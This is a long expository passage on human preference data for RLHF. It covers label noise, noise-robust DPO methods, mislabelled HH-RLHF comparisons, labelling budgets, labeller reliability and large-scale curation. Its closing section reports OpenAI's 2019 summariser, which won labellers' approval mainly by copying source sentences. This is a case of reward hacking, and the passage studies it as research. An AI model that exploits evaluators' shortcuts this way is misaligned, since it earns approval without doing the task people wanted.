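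A stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model did not generally help against label noise, which makes sense if the noise already makes the policy change too little. Filtering out comparisons with close scores helped against the two kinds of noise that concentrate there, even when it removed more than half of the data. It did not help against random flips, which are as common among clear cases as among close ones. The filter also relied on the reward model that defined the correct labels, which no real developer would have.

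Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) studied only the reward model in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They trained four models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each of four public datasets, and measured accuracy as how often each model gave the chosen answer the higher score. With 30% of the training labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%. The probabilities the models assigned to the chosen answers also moved towards 0.5.

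The formula predicts this. Random flips don't change which of two scores is higher on average, which is all that accuracy depends on, but they shrink the gap between the scores and so lower confidence. Small gaps can lower a policy's win rate even while accuracy holds up, because the gaps determine how far the policy moves from its starting point. The noise levels also differ. Shen and colleagues' figures are for 30% noise, where Gao and colleagues also found moderate losses, with steep losses only above 40%.

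Shen and colleagues nonetheless overstate their result when they call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant". Random guessing achieves 50%, so a percentage of peak accuracy understates how much a model has lost. If a model's peak is 70%, keeping 78.9% of it means an accuracy of 55%, which is about a quarter of its original lead over guessing. Keeping 95% would preserve more than four-fifths of that lead. The datasets therefore range from robust to rather fragile. The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

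Lowering a reward model's confidence can help if the model is overconfident. This was the case on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI, where flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

Luo and colleagues measured greater harm from moderate noise in a 2026 experiment. They tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons with some labels flipped, then compared it with the same model tuned on the unflipped labels. A 50% win rate would mean the flipped labels did no harm. The model tuned on flipped labels won 45.9% of the time with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. This is a harder test than Google's, because the opponent had also been through preference tuning. A noisy dataset can therefore be well worth using even if it is much worse than a clean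 one.

### Correcting for a known noise rate

A developer who knows the noise rate can subtract its average effect during training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the loss for each comparison with

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label as given}) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the right label is A. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the dataset says A, and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}(A) - \varepsilon\mathcal{L}(B)$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it says B, and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}(B) - \varepsilon\mathcal{L}(A)$. In the average, the terms with $\mathcal{L}(B)$ cancel and what remains is

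$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]\,\mathcal{L}(A) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(A)$$

Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives exactly the loss that clean labels would have produced.

The correction works only on average, and it makes the loss vary more from one comparison to the next. In the earlier example with A one point ahead, correcting for 30% noise changes the loss for a vote for A from 0.31 to −0.44, and for a vote for B from 1.31 to 2.06. Their average, weighted 70 to 30, is again 0.31, but the gap between them is two and a half times as wide, so the method needs more data than training on clean labels. The corrected loss can also fall below zero, and a model flexible enough to memorise every label can push it down without limit by growing ever more confident in each label, including the wrong ones.

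Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-2 model that completed film reviews. A classifier scored how positive the completions were. With 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO finished at 0.88 out of 1, and the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as with clean labels. Applying the correction to a reward model before PPO raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94. But positive sentiment is an easy target, and the researchers had removed close comparisons before adding the noise.

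The theory requires a known noise rate that is the same for every comparison. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. But if the held-out labels contain the same shared mistakes, a rate that leads the model to reproduce them will score well. Estimating the rate from how often labellers agree is no safer, because shared mistakes raise agreement.

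The corrected loss may fall short even when it is given the true flip rate. In Luo and colleagues' Qwen experiment, which used the true rate, it raised the win rate at 30% flips from 34.5% to 40.0%, recovering only about a third of the drop. Conservative DPO, an older method that adds a little of the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, did worse than ordinary DPO at every noise level they tried.

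### Treating each comparison differently

Newer methods drop the assumption that every label is equally suspect. One approach uses the split among several labellers. DPO-PRO, which Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the share $q$ that preferred A and trains on the least convenient share within a margin of

$$\sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

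where the developer chooses $\rho$. If three out of four labellers prefer A and $\rho$ is 0.03, the margin is 0.075. A model that already favours A is then trained as though only 67.5% preferred it. The margin is widest when labellers are evenly split and vanishes when they are unanimous, so the method discourages confidence where people disagree.

When each comparison has a single label, $q$ is 0 or 1, the margin is zero, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. It therefore offers no protection against wrong labels in the many datasets labelled this way, unless the developer softens the labels artificially.

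DPO-PRO's results are also weaker than Kim and colleagues describe. They write that it beat its rivals at every noise level when a reward model was the judge, but in their table its three settings had win rates of 27.0% to 27.8% at 30% noise, below ordinary DPO's 28.2%. It led by up to about two points at 60% noise. Most labels are wrong at that level, so a method can come out ahead simply by learning less from them.

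In a second test, on scoring rules for allocating phone calls in a maternal health programme, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of the time at 30% noise, compared with 45.0% for ordinary DPO. Without noise, DPO-PRO won only 35.3% of the time. Nothing in the method explains why corrupted labels should nearly double its win rate, so the gain is hard to trust.

Another approach uses the model in training to judge the labels. ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, repeatedly sets aside the comparisons that the model fits worst, and limits the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model. They report that its win rate fell by at most 4% when they flipped 40% of the labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) estimates whether each label is right, reversed or a tie, and blends three training signals accordingly: one that reinforces the label, one that reverses it, and one that discourages a strong preference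 either way. Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight between 1 (trusted) and 0 (reversed), and leaves the weight at 1 unless the model clearly disagrees with the label.

Luo and colleagues compared the last two with the older methods in their Qwen experiment. The figures are win rates against ordinary DPO on unflipped labels, with a separate reward model as the judge:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
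|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Corrected loss, true rate given | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Finding the wrong labels can't fully explain these impressive results. In this experiment, PLC-DPO applied its corrections to flipped and unflipped comparisons at the same rate. RW-DPO was more selective, but it caught only about 30% of the flips, and at most half of the labels it flagged were wrong. Both methods also beat DPO with no labels flipped. They may be repairing errors already in UltraFeedback, or they may stop the model from fitting the labels too closely.

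Robust methods can also fail when researchers other than their developers apply them. Cho and colleagues ran several of them with fixed settings on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. ROPO averaged a win rate of 46.7% against ordinary DPO and fell to 12.7% in its worst case. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%, but Cho and colleagues developed it, so their test may favour it.

There is also a limit to what any method can learn from one label. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true preference exactly, and considered a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether a given label had been flipped with probability

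$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

where $d$ is the true score gap. For a comparison on which 90% of people agree, the error is 10%. When only 60% agree it is 40%, because four in ten votes for the less popular answer are then honest opinions and not mistakes.

Mistakes that many labellers share do even more harm to these methods. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method's evidence may be misleading when the policy and its frozen copy have the same systematic errors. For example, if most labellers favour long answers and the policy learns to do the same, the method would treat a correct vote for a short answer as a likely error and reverse it.

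### What simulated flips leave out

Google's experiment could not detect mistakes that the human labellers shared. The researchers had trained their reference reward model on human comparisons and measured everything else against it, so any bias common to those labellers was treated as correct. The results show how well training works when labels depart from human judgement, but they don't measure the effect of faults in that judgement.

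Real mistakes also depend on what the answers contain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists longer answers that look more helpful, fluent answers that are wrong, and labellers whose standards drift over time. Random flips don't reproduce these patterns, so they are a poor basis for deciding that a particular group of labellers is good enough.

Experiments that simulate labelling errors by flipping labels assume that each comparison has a right order, but real comparisons may not have one. If both answers are dangerous, or two people want different things from a travel recommendation, relabelling can't produce a correct label. When experimenters flip labels in a public dataset, they also add errors to those already there. If 20% of the labels are wrong and an experimenter flips a random 30% of the dataset, 38% end up wrong rather than 50%, because some of the flips correct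 existing errors.

Tests like Shen and colleagues' also don't cover how the policy's answers change during training, so a reward model that ranks held-out comparisons well may still score later answers inaccurately.

### Wrong labels in a real dataset

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for genuine labelling mistakes in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset labelled by crowdworkers. They trained ten reward models on it, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the models' score differences between the two answers in each comparison. For about 25% of the training comparisons, the average favoured the answer that the labeller had rejected, even though the models had trained on those labels.

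The researchers asked GPT-4 to relabel a held-out set, because a label can be right even when ten similar reward models disagree with it. GPT-4's labels matched 95.6% of the originals among the 500 comparisons where the reward models' scores most strongly supported the original label, and only 16.4% among the 500 where the scores most strongly contradicted it. Where the average gap between the two responses' scores was near zero, 54.4% matched, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

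Wang and colleagues then sorted the training data by average gap, divided it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than random guessing on held-out comparisons, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Most of the useful information was therefore in the remaining 60%. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data useful for training.

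Wrong labels also made the trained policy worse. The researchers ran PPO without the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model, to expose differences between reward models. With a reward model trained on the original labels, the policy's divergence rose sharply and fluctuated late in training. With reward models trained on corrected or softened labels, it grew steadily. GPT-4 also judged the answers from these later policies to be clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests.

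If a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong, flipping a further 30% at random makes 40% of them wrong, the level at which performance began to fall steeply in Google's test. This may be why added noise hurt HH-RLHF the most in Shen and colleagues' test. They also suspected that the dataset was already noisy, because reward models trained on it lost confidence faster than most as noise increased.

Ten models trained on the same data can all learn its repeated errors and then fail to flag them. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) reduced this risk in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* by using eight public reward models developed elsewhere. All eight contradicted 7% of HH-RLHF's labels, and five to seven of them contradicted another 19%.

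Three people then judged 160 of the comparisons again, and could call both answers good or both bad. Where all eight reward models had disagreed with the original label, the three judges often sided with the models, and the researchers attributed 64% of those cases to simple mislabelling. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other suggestions, and the labeller chose an answer that recommended board games again over one that proposed dancing, hiking and cooking. In other cases, the problem was often the comparison itself. In the harmlessness part of the dataset, the judges frequently found both answers bad, an option the original labellers did not have.

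Yeh and colleagues used these findings to build a cleaned dataset, HH-Clean. They reversed the labels that all eight reward models rejected, and removed the harmlessness comparisons on which only one to three of the models agreed with the labeller. They kept other disputed comparisons, which they took to reflect real differences in taste. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, tuned on HH-Clean with DPO, won or tied on 77% of 100 test prompts against the same model tuned on the original data. With three other tuning methods, the rate was 71% to 73%. These figures include ties, so they overstate how often the cleaned data produced a better answer.

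The paper's other main result is weaker evidence. A model tuned on HH-Clean predicted 83% of preferences correctly, compared with 72% for one tuned on the original data, but each was tested on its own test set. Cleaning a test set removes contested comparisons and makes the remaining labels agree more with the reward models, so a model can score higher without being better.

Both studies also used versions of GPT-4 to judge the final answers, and Yeh and colleagues note that strong public reward models typically learn from datasets with AI labels, such as UltraFeedback. Relabelling human data with these reward models may correct human mistakes, but it also moves the data towards the preferences of AI judges, and an AI judge will then reward the result. Some of the corrections were almost certainly right, as the board game example shows. It is less certain how much better people would find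 the resulting model, because a higher GPT-4 win rate could come from fewer mistakes, a closer match to GPT-4's preferences, or both.

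## More labels, repeated labels or better labels: spending a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed labelling budget can buy many cheap comparisons, pay several people to judge each one, or pay more per label and get fewer. The right choice depends on the noise rate, the price of a label and the cost of producing another pair of answers. If the errors are random, a short calculation can compare the options.

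### The break-even price of a cleaner label

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer answers that contain a worked example, and that a share $p$ of them do. Random noise at rate $\varepsilon$ pulls the observed share towards one half, leaving a gap of $(1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac{1}{2})$. If opinion is fairly evenly divided, the chance variation in the average of $n$ labels (its standard error) is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, with or without noise. Dividing the gap by the chance variation gives the strength of the signal:

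$$2\sqrt{n}\,(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If noise halves the factor $1-2\varepsilon$, the developer has to double $\sqrt{n}$ to make up for it, which takes four times as many labels. In general, the number of labels needed is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$:

| Noise rate | Labels needed to match 1,000 perfect ones |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,235 |
| 10% | 1,563 |
| 20% | 2,778 |
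| 30% | 6,250 |
| 40% | 25,000 |
| 45% | 100,000 |

A developer therefore needs four times as many labels at 30% noise as at 10%. If new pairs of answers cost nothing, a label with 10% noise is worth up to four times the price of a label with 30% noise. If each pair costs $g$ to produce, and the cleaner and noisier labels cost $c_1$ and $c_2$, the two are equally good value when

$$\frac{g + c_1}{g + c_2} = \left(\frac{1-2\varepsilon_1}{1-2\varepsilon_2}\right)^2$$

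If a noisy label costs 20 cents and a pair of responses costs 10 cents, the developer can pay up to $1.10 for the cleaner label. The case for careful labellers is stronger when pairs are expensive, because a bad label wastes the money spent on the pair as well as the labeller's fee.

By the same formula, cutting label noise from 40% to 30% makes each label worth four times as much, while cutting it from 10% to zero makes each label worth only 56% more. Improving mediocre labellers is therefore a better use of the budget than perfecting good ones.

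When a preference is clear, noise increases the number of labels needed by more than the table suggests. If 90% of people prefer the same answer, clean labels hardly vary, so noise adds variation as well as weakening the signal. Detecting such a preference takes about six times as many labels at 30% noise as at 10%.

Collecting more labels does not reduce errors that labellers share. Suppose a common bias shifts the observed share of labellers who prefer one response by five percentage points. After 100 labels, chance variation is also about five points, and from then on the bias is the larger part of the error. Even an infinite number of labels beyond the first 100 would reduce the total error by less than a third.

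### Three votes on one pair, or one vote on each of three

Researchers studied repeated labelling well before preference tuning of language models. In *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label short texts. For rating the emotions in news headlines, they needed an average of four workers' labels to match the quality of one expert's. In the same year, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found in *Get Another Label?* that labelling items repeatedly can improve both the labels and the trained model, but not always. They found it more worthwhile when labels are noisy and new items are expensive.

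Take labellers who are right 70% of the time and make independent errors. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

That improvement takes three labels, which the developer could have used on three different pairs instead. If a label is right with probability $q$, its value as training data is proportional to $(2q-1)^2$, the same quantity as $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. One label here is worth 0.16 of a perfect label, and the majority vote is worth 0.32. Three single labels on three different pairs are worth 0.48, about 50% more than the vote.

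Some of the loss comes from recording only the winner. A unanimous vote is right 93% of the time, but a two-to-one vote is right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single label. Giving unanimous pairs more weight in training raises the value of the three labels to 0.37, still less than 0.48.

Repeats become the better buy when new pairs are expensive enough. Setting the value per dollar of the two plans equal gives the point at which a plain majority vote overtakes single labels:

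| Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of a majority of three | Repeats win if a new pair costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.7 times a label |
| 70% | 78.4% | 1.0 times a label |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1.7 times a label |
| 90% | 97.2% | 4.1 times a label |

A cheaper plan is to buy two labels and pay for a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same result as a majority vote of three, but at 70% accuracy it takes 2.42 labels on average. It beats single labels once a pair of responses costs more than 0.4 times as much as a label. Sheng and colleagues likewise favoured repeating labels only for items whose answer was uncertain.

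Short chatbot answers cost very little to generate, so one label per pair is usually better for training data. Repeated labels make more sense when prompts are scarce, for instance because specialists have to write them. They are also useful in test sets, where a wrong gold label distorts every later measurement.

In OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons from labellers they had trained. On comparisons that several people had judged, one label matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time and a majority of three matched it 77% of the time. The team still bought only one label for most pairs so that it could cover more pairs.

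Their figures support that decision. The majority vote was worth about 1.5 times as much as a single label and cost three times as much. The researchers' own choices, which served as the gold labels, were noisy too, but independent noise in them reduces both values by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. A new pair would have had to cost nearly three times as much as a label before repeated labels became the better use of the budget.

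### Estimating each labeller's reliability

A majority vote gives every labeller the same weight, which is wasteful when some are much better than others. Suppose one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. Their majority vote is right 79% of the time, so the developer would get more accurate labels by ignoring the two weaker labellers.

When each labeller's reliability $q$ is known and their errors are independent, the best rule weights each vote by $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. The careful labeller's vote then has weight 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so the careful labeller outvotes the other two even when they agree. A labeller who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which reverses the vote.

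*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate labellers' reliability without gold labels. The method starts with a rough guess at the right labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each labeller's error rates by comparing their labels with that guess, then uses those rates to weight the votes and improve the guess. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle, gradually giving less weight to labellers who often disagree with reliable ones.

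Several people have to label the same items for this to work, so the method is of no direct use when each comparison has one label. It also depends on labellers differing in quality, as Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, found with real labels for classifying online comments. Their own method learns each labeller's reliability while it trains the classifier. For the first two tasks below, they built pools from the 150 crowdworkers who agreed most with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed least. For the third they used trained raters of similar quality. The figures are the accuracy of a language model with 250 million parameters:

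| Treatment of the labels | Personal attacks | Toxicity | Emotions (trained raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on every label as given | 84.6% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| Majority vote | 84.9% | 66.6% | 61.6% |
| Dawid-Skene | 91.6% | 69.9% | 60.6% |
| REALM | 93.5% | 73.1% | 61.5% |

On toxicity, majority voting was worse than using the labels unchanged, and Dawid-Skene didn't help either. With the trained raters, no method made much difference. The gains on personal attacks are probably larger than a developer would normally see, because few real pools consist only of the best and worst workers.

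Careless labellers are also harder to spot in preference data than in many classification tasks, because preference questions usually have only two options and a random click is right half the time. In a simulation with two-option questions, REALM ranked the labellers correctly but gave a labeller who was right 90% of the time an estimated reliability of only 0.28.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) tested weighting preference votes by each labeller's reliability, using simulated labellers who compared clips of walking robots. In crowds of 7 to 15, weighted votes usually beat majority votes, and the advantage was largest when labellers' error rates differed widely.

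### RE-PO and its 227 labellers

A newer method, RE-PO, estimates labellers' reliability without needing several labels per pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the policy in training as a second opinion on every label. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy currently assigns to the labeller's choice being the right one, and $\eta$ the labeller's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

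$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose the policy gives a labeller's choice a 20% chance of being right. The formula then gives the label a 69% chance of being correct if the labeller's reliability is 0.9, and a 27% chance if it is 0.6. Training weights the label by this probability, $w$, and the reversed label by $1-w$, so it mostly follows the more reliable labeller and mostly reverses the other. After each batch, RE-PO moves its estimate of a labeller's reliability towards the average $w$ of that person's labels.

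Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, whose training data has labels from 227 people. They tuned two models with DPO and with RE-PO's version of it, then had a language model compare the answers with a set of reference answers. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1% with RE-PO for Llama 3 8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral 7B. RE-PO rated most labellers as highly reliable and a minority much less so.

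It's not clear how much of the gain came from telling labellers apart. On another dataset, which didn't identify its labellers, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one person. Mistral's win rate still rose from 28.5% to 35.5%, a larger gain than on MultiPref. The 35.5% came from assuming a starting reliability of 0.9, while starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave about 31%.

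RE-PO also cannot distinguish poor judgement from unusual taste. Like PLC-DPO, it could reverse a careful labeller's votes for short answers if the policy had learned to favour long ones, and it would then give less weight to that person's other labels.

No kind of vote corrects a mistake that most labellers share. If 70% of labellers wrongly prefer the answer about the sea, a single label is right 30% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 22% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is almost never right. Dawid-Skene can make this worse, because it gives less weight to the people who know the physics when they keep disagreeing with the consensus. RE-PO could help if the policy already preferred the true explanation, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead it to give more weight to the wrong labels.

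### What each doubling buys

More comparisons usually help, but the gains are modest. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 therefore raised accuracy by only slightly more than three points.

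Cleaner labels may not improve accuracy much more. If cutting the noise rate from 30% to 10% is equivalent to doubling the number of labels twice, it would add about two points of accuracy. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from one summarisation dataset to a different kind of improvement, and because the errors were not all random.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing weaker labels from their data. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them still made reward models more accurate. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

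This makes sense if the weaker labels were still right more often than not. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the best labellers on the easiest. If half of the labels came from each extreme, training on all of them would give about 2% more information than training on the better half alone, so removing the weaker half would not help. Keeping the weaker labels but giving them less weight would give 18% more than the better half alone.

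Dropping the less accurate labellers helps when the differences in accuracy are larger. If half of the labels are 90% accurate and half are 60% accurate, the better half alone is worth 28% more than the whole set weighted equally. Labels that are usually wrong do even more harm, as in the part of HH-RLHF where reversing the labels made the data useful.

These calculations apply to labels the developer already has. A weak labeller's existing labels may be worth keeping even if buying more of them would be a poor use of the budget.

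### Small sets of demonstrations and large sets of comparisons

Meta treated demonstrations and comparisons differently when it trained Llama 2. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues report that they stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540 because a limited number of good ones had proved sufficient. Their results had improved when they set aside millions of examples from other sources and used fewer, better ones from their own vendors. But they collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and, with public datasets added, trained their reward models on about 2.9 million. Shen and colleagues note that the reward models' accuracy was still improving at that size.

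*LIMA* (2023) provides the best-known evidence that a small set of demonstrations can be enough to tune a model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 selected prompts and answers, without preference tuning. People judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The experiment suggests that a strong pretrained model can learn the style of a good assistant from a few examples, but it did not test how many comparisons a reward model needs.

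Small sets of comparisons can outperform large ones when they suit the task better. Shen and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. A model trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, beat one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. But SafeRLHF did best on safety at every dataset size, while HH-RLHF did best on reasoning. The result is therefore better evidence for choosing relevant comparisons than for using fewer of them.

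In the same experiment, adding more data from one source often left the RewardBench score unchanged and sometimes lowered it, even though accuracy on held-out comparisons from that source kept improving. SafeRLHF's held-out accuracy improved the most, by between 2.4% and 4.7% each time the data doubled. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing a preference dataset also report how well a model does with only 10% to 25% of it, which would show buyers and users whether the rest was worth collecting.

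HelpSteer2, which used several labellers per comparison, is a better example of paying for quality. Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA released it in 2024 with only about 10,000 pairs of answers. A reward model they trained on it scored 92% on RewardBench, the highest score at the time, but the model had 340 billion parameters, so the result can't be attributed to the dataset alone.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared public datasets more evenly by training the same kind of reward model on each one. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 63.6, behind the AI-labelled UltraFeedback at 68.8 but ahead of a set of about 100,000 votes by Arena's users at 61.7. The Arena votes did score highest on the one benchmark made from Arena votes. A model trained on all the datasets combined scored 68.9, slightly below the best single dataset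 at 69.4.

Public forums offer far more judgements than a labelling budget can buy. In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues trained preference models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons derived from forum votes. With more data, the models got steadily better at detecting deliberately flawed answers. Larger models also did better on questions with objective answers, but scale brought no consistent gain on subjective preferences. This fits the distinction between random and shared errors, though differences in taste between forum voters and the benchmarks' labellers would also produce the same pattern. Training on forum votes first also helped models that then learned from smaller sets of human preferences, so votes can be a useful first stage even where they are a poor substitute for labels.

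### Forty million comparisons, before and after curation

Liu and colleagues also ran the most detailed public test of scale against quality. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contained prompts or answers written by language models, and many of the labels came from models too. They kept 26 million comparisons and used them to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 family of reward models.

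In the first stage, a language model described each comparison's task type, how objective and controversial it was, what a good answer should contain, and how to judge it. Human labellers then checked a small share of the comparisons under a strict protocol to produce the gold labels. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult leading AI models but had to make the final decision themselves.

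The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons labelled by language models and tested it against the gold labels. For each comparison it got wrong or predicted with low confidence, they looked for up to eight similar comparisons in the unchecked data. Language models labelled these, given related examples with human labels. The researchers repeated this process eight times, producing about a million comparisons.

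The second stage needed no further human work. The researchers trained a separate reward model only on the human-checked labels and used it to filter the remaining data. They kept a comparison if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models.

The largest reward model in the main series has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks. An experimental version, which also trained on the rejected comparisons with their labels reversed, averaged 88.6. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

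To separate scale from curation, Liu and colleagues used an early version of the dataset with 16 million comparisons. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons gave no improvement over the model trained on the small starting set. With curated data, scores kept rising as the dataset grew. In the first stage, the average scores were:

| Training data | Starting set | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
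| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

A model trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons, 1.8% of the 16 million, beat the previous best open model. So the curated data was much more useful per comparison. But volume still mattered, because the largest gains came in the second stage, when the researchers added the most data.

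Another experiment shows how much the labellers' working conditions matter. The same people curated three similar sets of comparisons, each time with different help:

| What the labellers had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No curation | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Descriptions and guidelines for each comparison | 72.1 |
| Guidelines, search engines and AI models, under the full protocol | 74.2 |

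Without help, the labellers improved the score by only 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the three sets themselves differed in quality by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 3.2 points under the full protocol is too large to explain that way. This suggests that developers can get more from spending on time and tools for existing labellers than from buying more labels from people who see only two answers.

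The experiment can't show whether the last improvement came from human care or from the AI models that the labellers consulted. A labeller who asks a strong model to check a proof and then accepts the answer adds little independent judgement. Still, in a related test, AI labels without human guidance raised the score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether newer reasoning models could do all the work without people.

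Human checks also support the second stage of filtering. People agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed, compared with 71% and 60% when two older reward models were used as the filter. A fairly small set of careful human labels made it possible to correct a much larger set.

The better reward models also produced better policies, at least on automatic benchmarks. Liu and colleagues used them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which averaged 40.9 on four tests of answer quality, compared with 34.4 when trained with the stronger of two earlier Skywork reward models.

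This success may not extend to matters of taste. The labellers gave priority to objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines made labels more consistent at the risk of losing minority preferences. Many benchmarks also use comparisons with a clear right answer, which favours a dataset built this way.

The labelling effort was small by commercial standards. Fewer than 20 trained labellers produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. At the stated cost of 10 to 70 cents each, the total would be between about $8,000 and $80,000, not counting unpaid work by some of the researchers.

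Liu and colleagues suggest splitting a $50,000 budget in half. The first $25,000 would buy 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each, and the second would buy 500,000 AI labels at 5 cents each and filter several million more comparisons at 1 cent each. The AI labels alone would use up the second $25,000, so the plan goes over budget. A developer could make it fit by buying fewer AI labels and keeping the human ones, since the AI labelling and the filter both depend on them.

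## Selecting, training and supervising paid labellers

In 2019 and again in 2020, OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Between the two projects, it overhauled how it managed its labellers. The projects are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of labeller training, although OpenAI changed much else too.

### The model that learned to copy

In the earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. For each text, a labeller picked the best of four summaries. The data company Scale AI supplied the labellers and checked their work. OpenAI gave the company brief instructions and about 100 example comparisons.

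The labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had barely learned to summarise. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, and its main skill was choosing which sentences to copy.

Labellers had instructions to penalise information that wasn't in the text, but none about copying. A copied sentence is nearly always faithful to its source. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. So labellers were rewarding accuracy, but the researchers suspected that labellers were also taking a shortcut, since checking whether a sentence appears in the post is much quicker than judging whether a summary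 captures the point. On Reddit, labellers even preferred the first three sentences of the post to the human-written summary 97% of the time.

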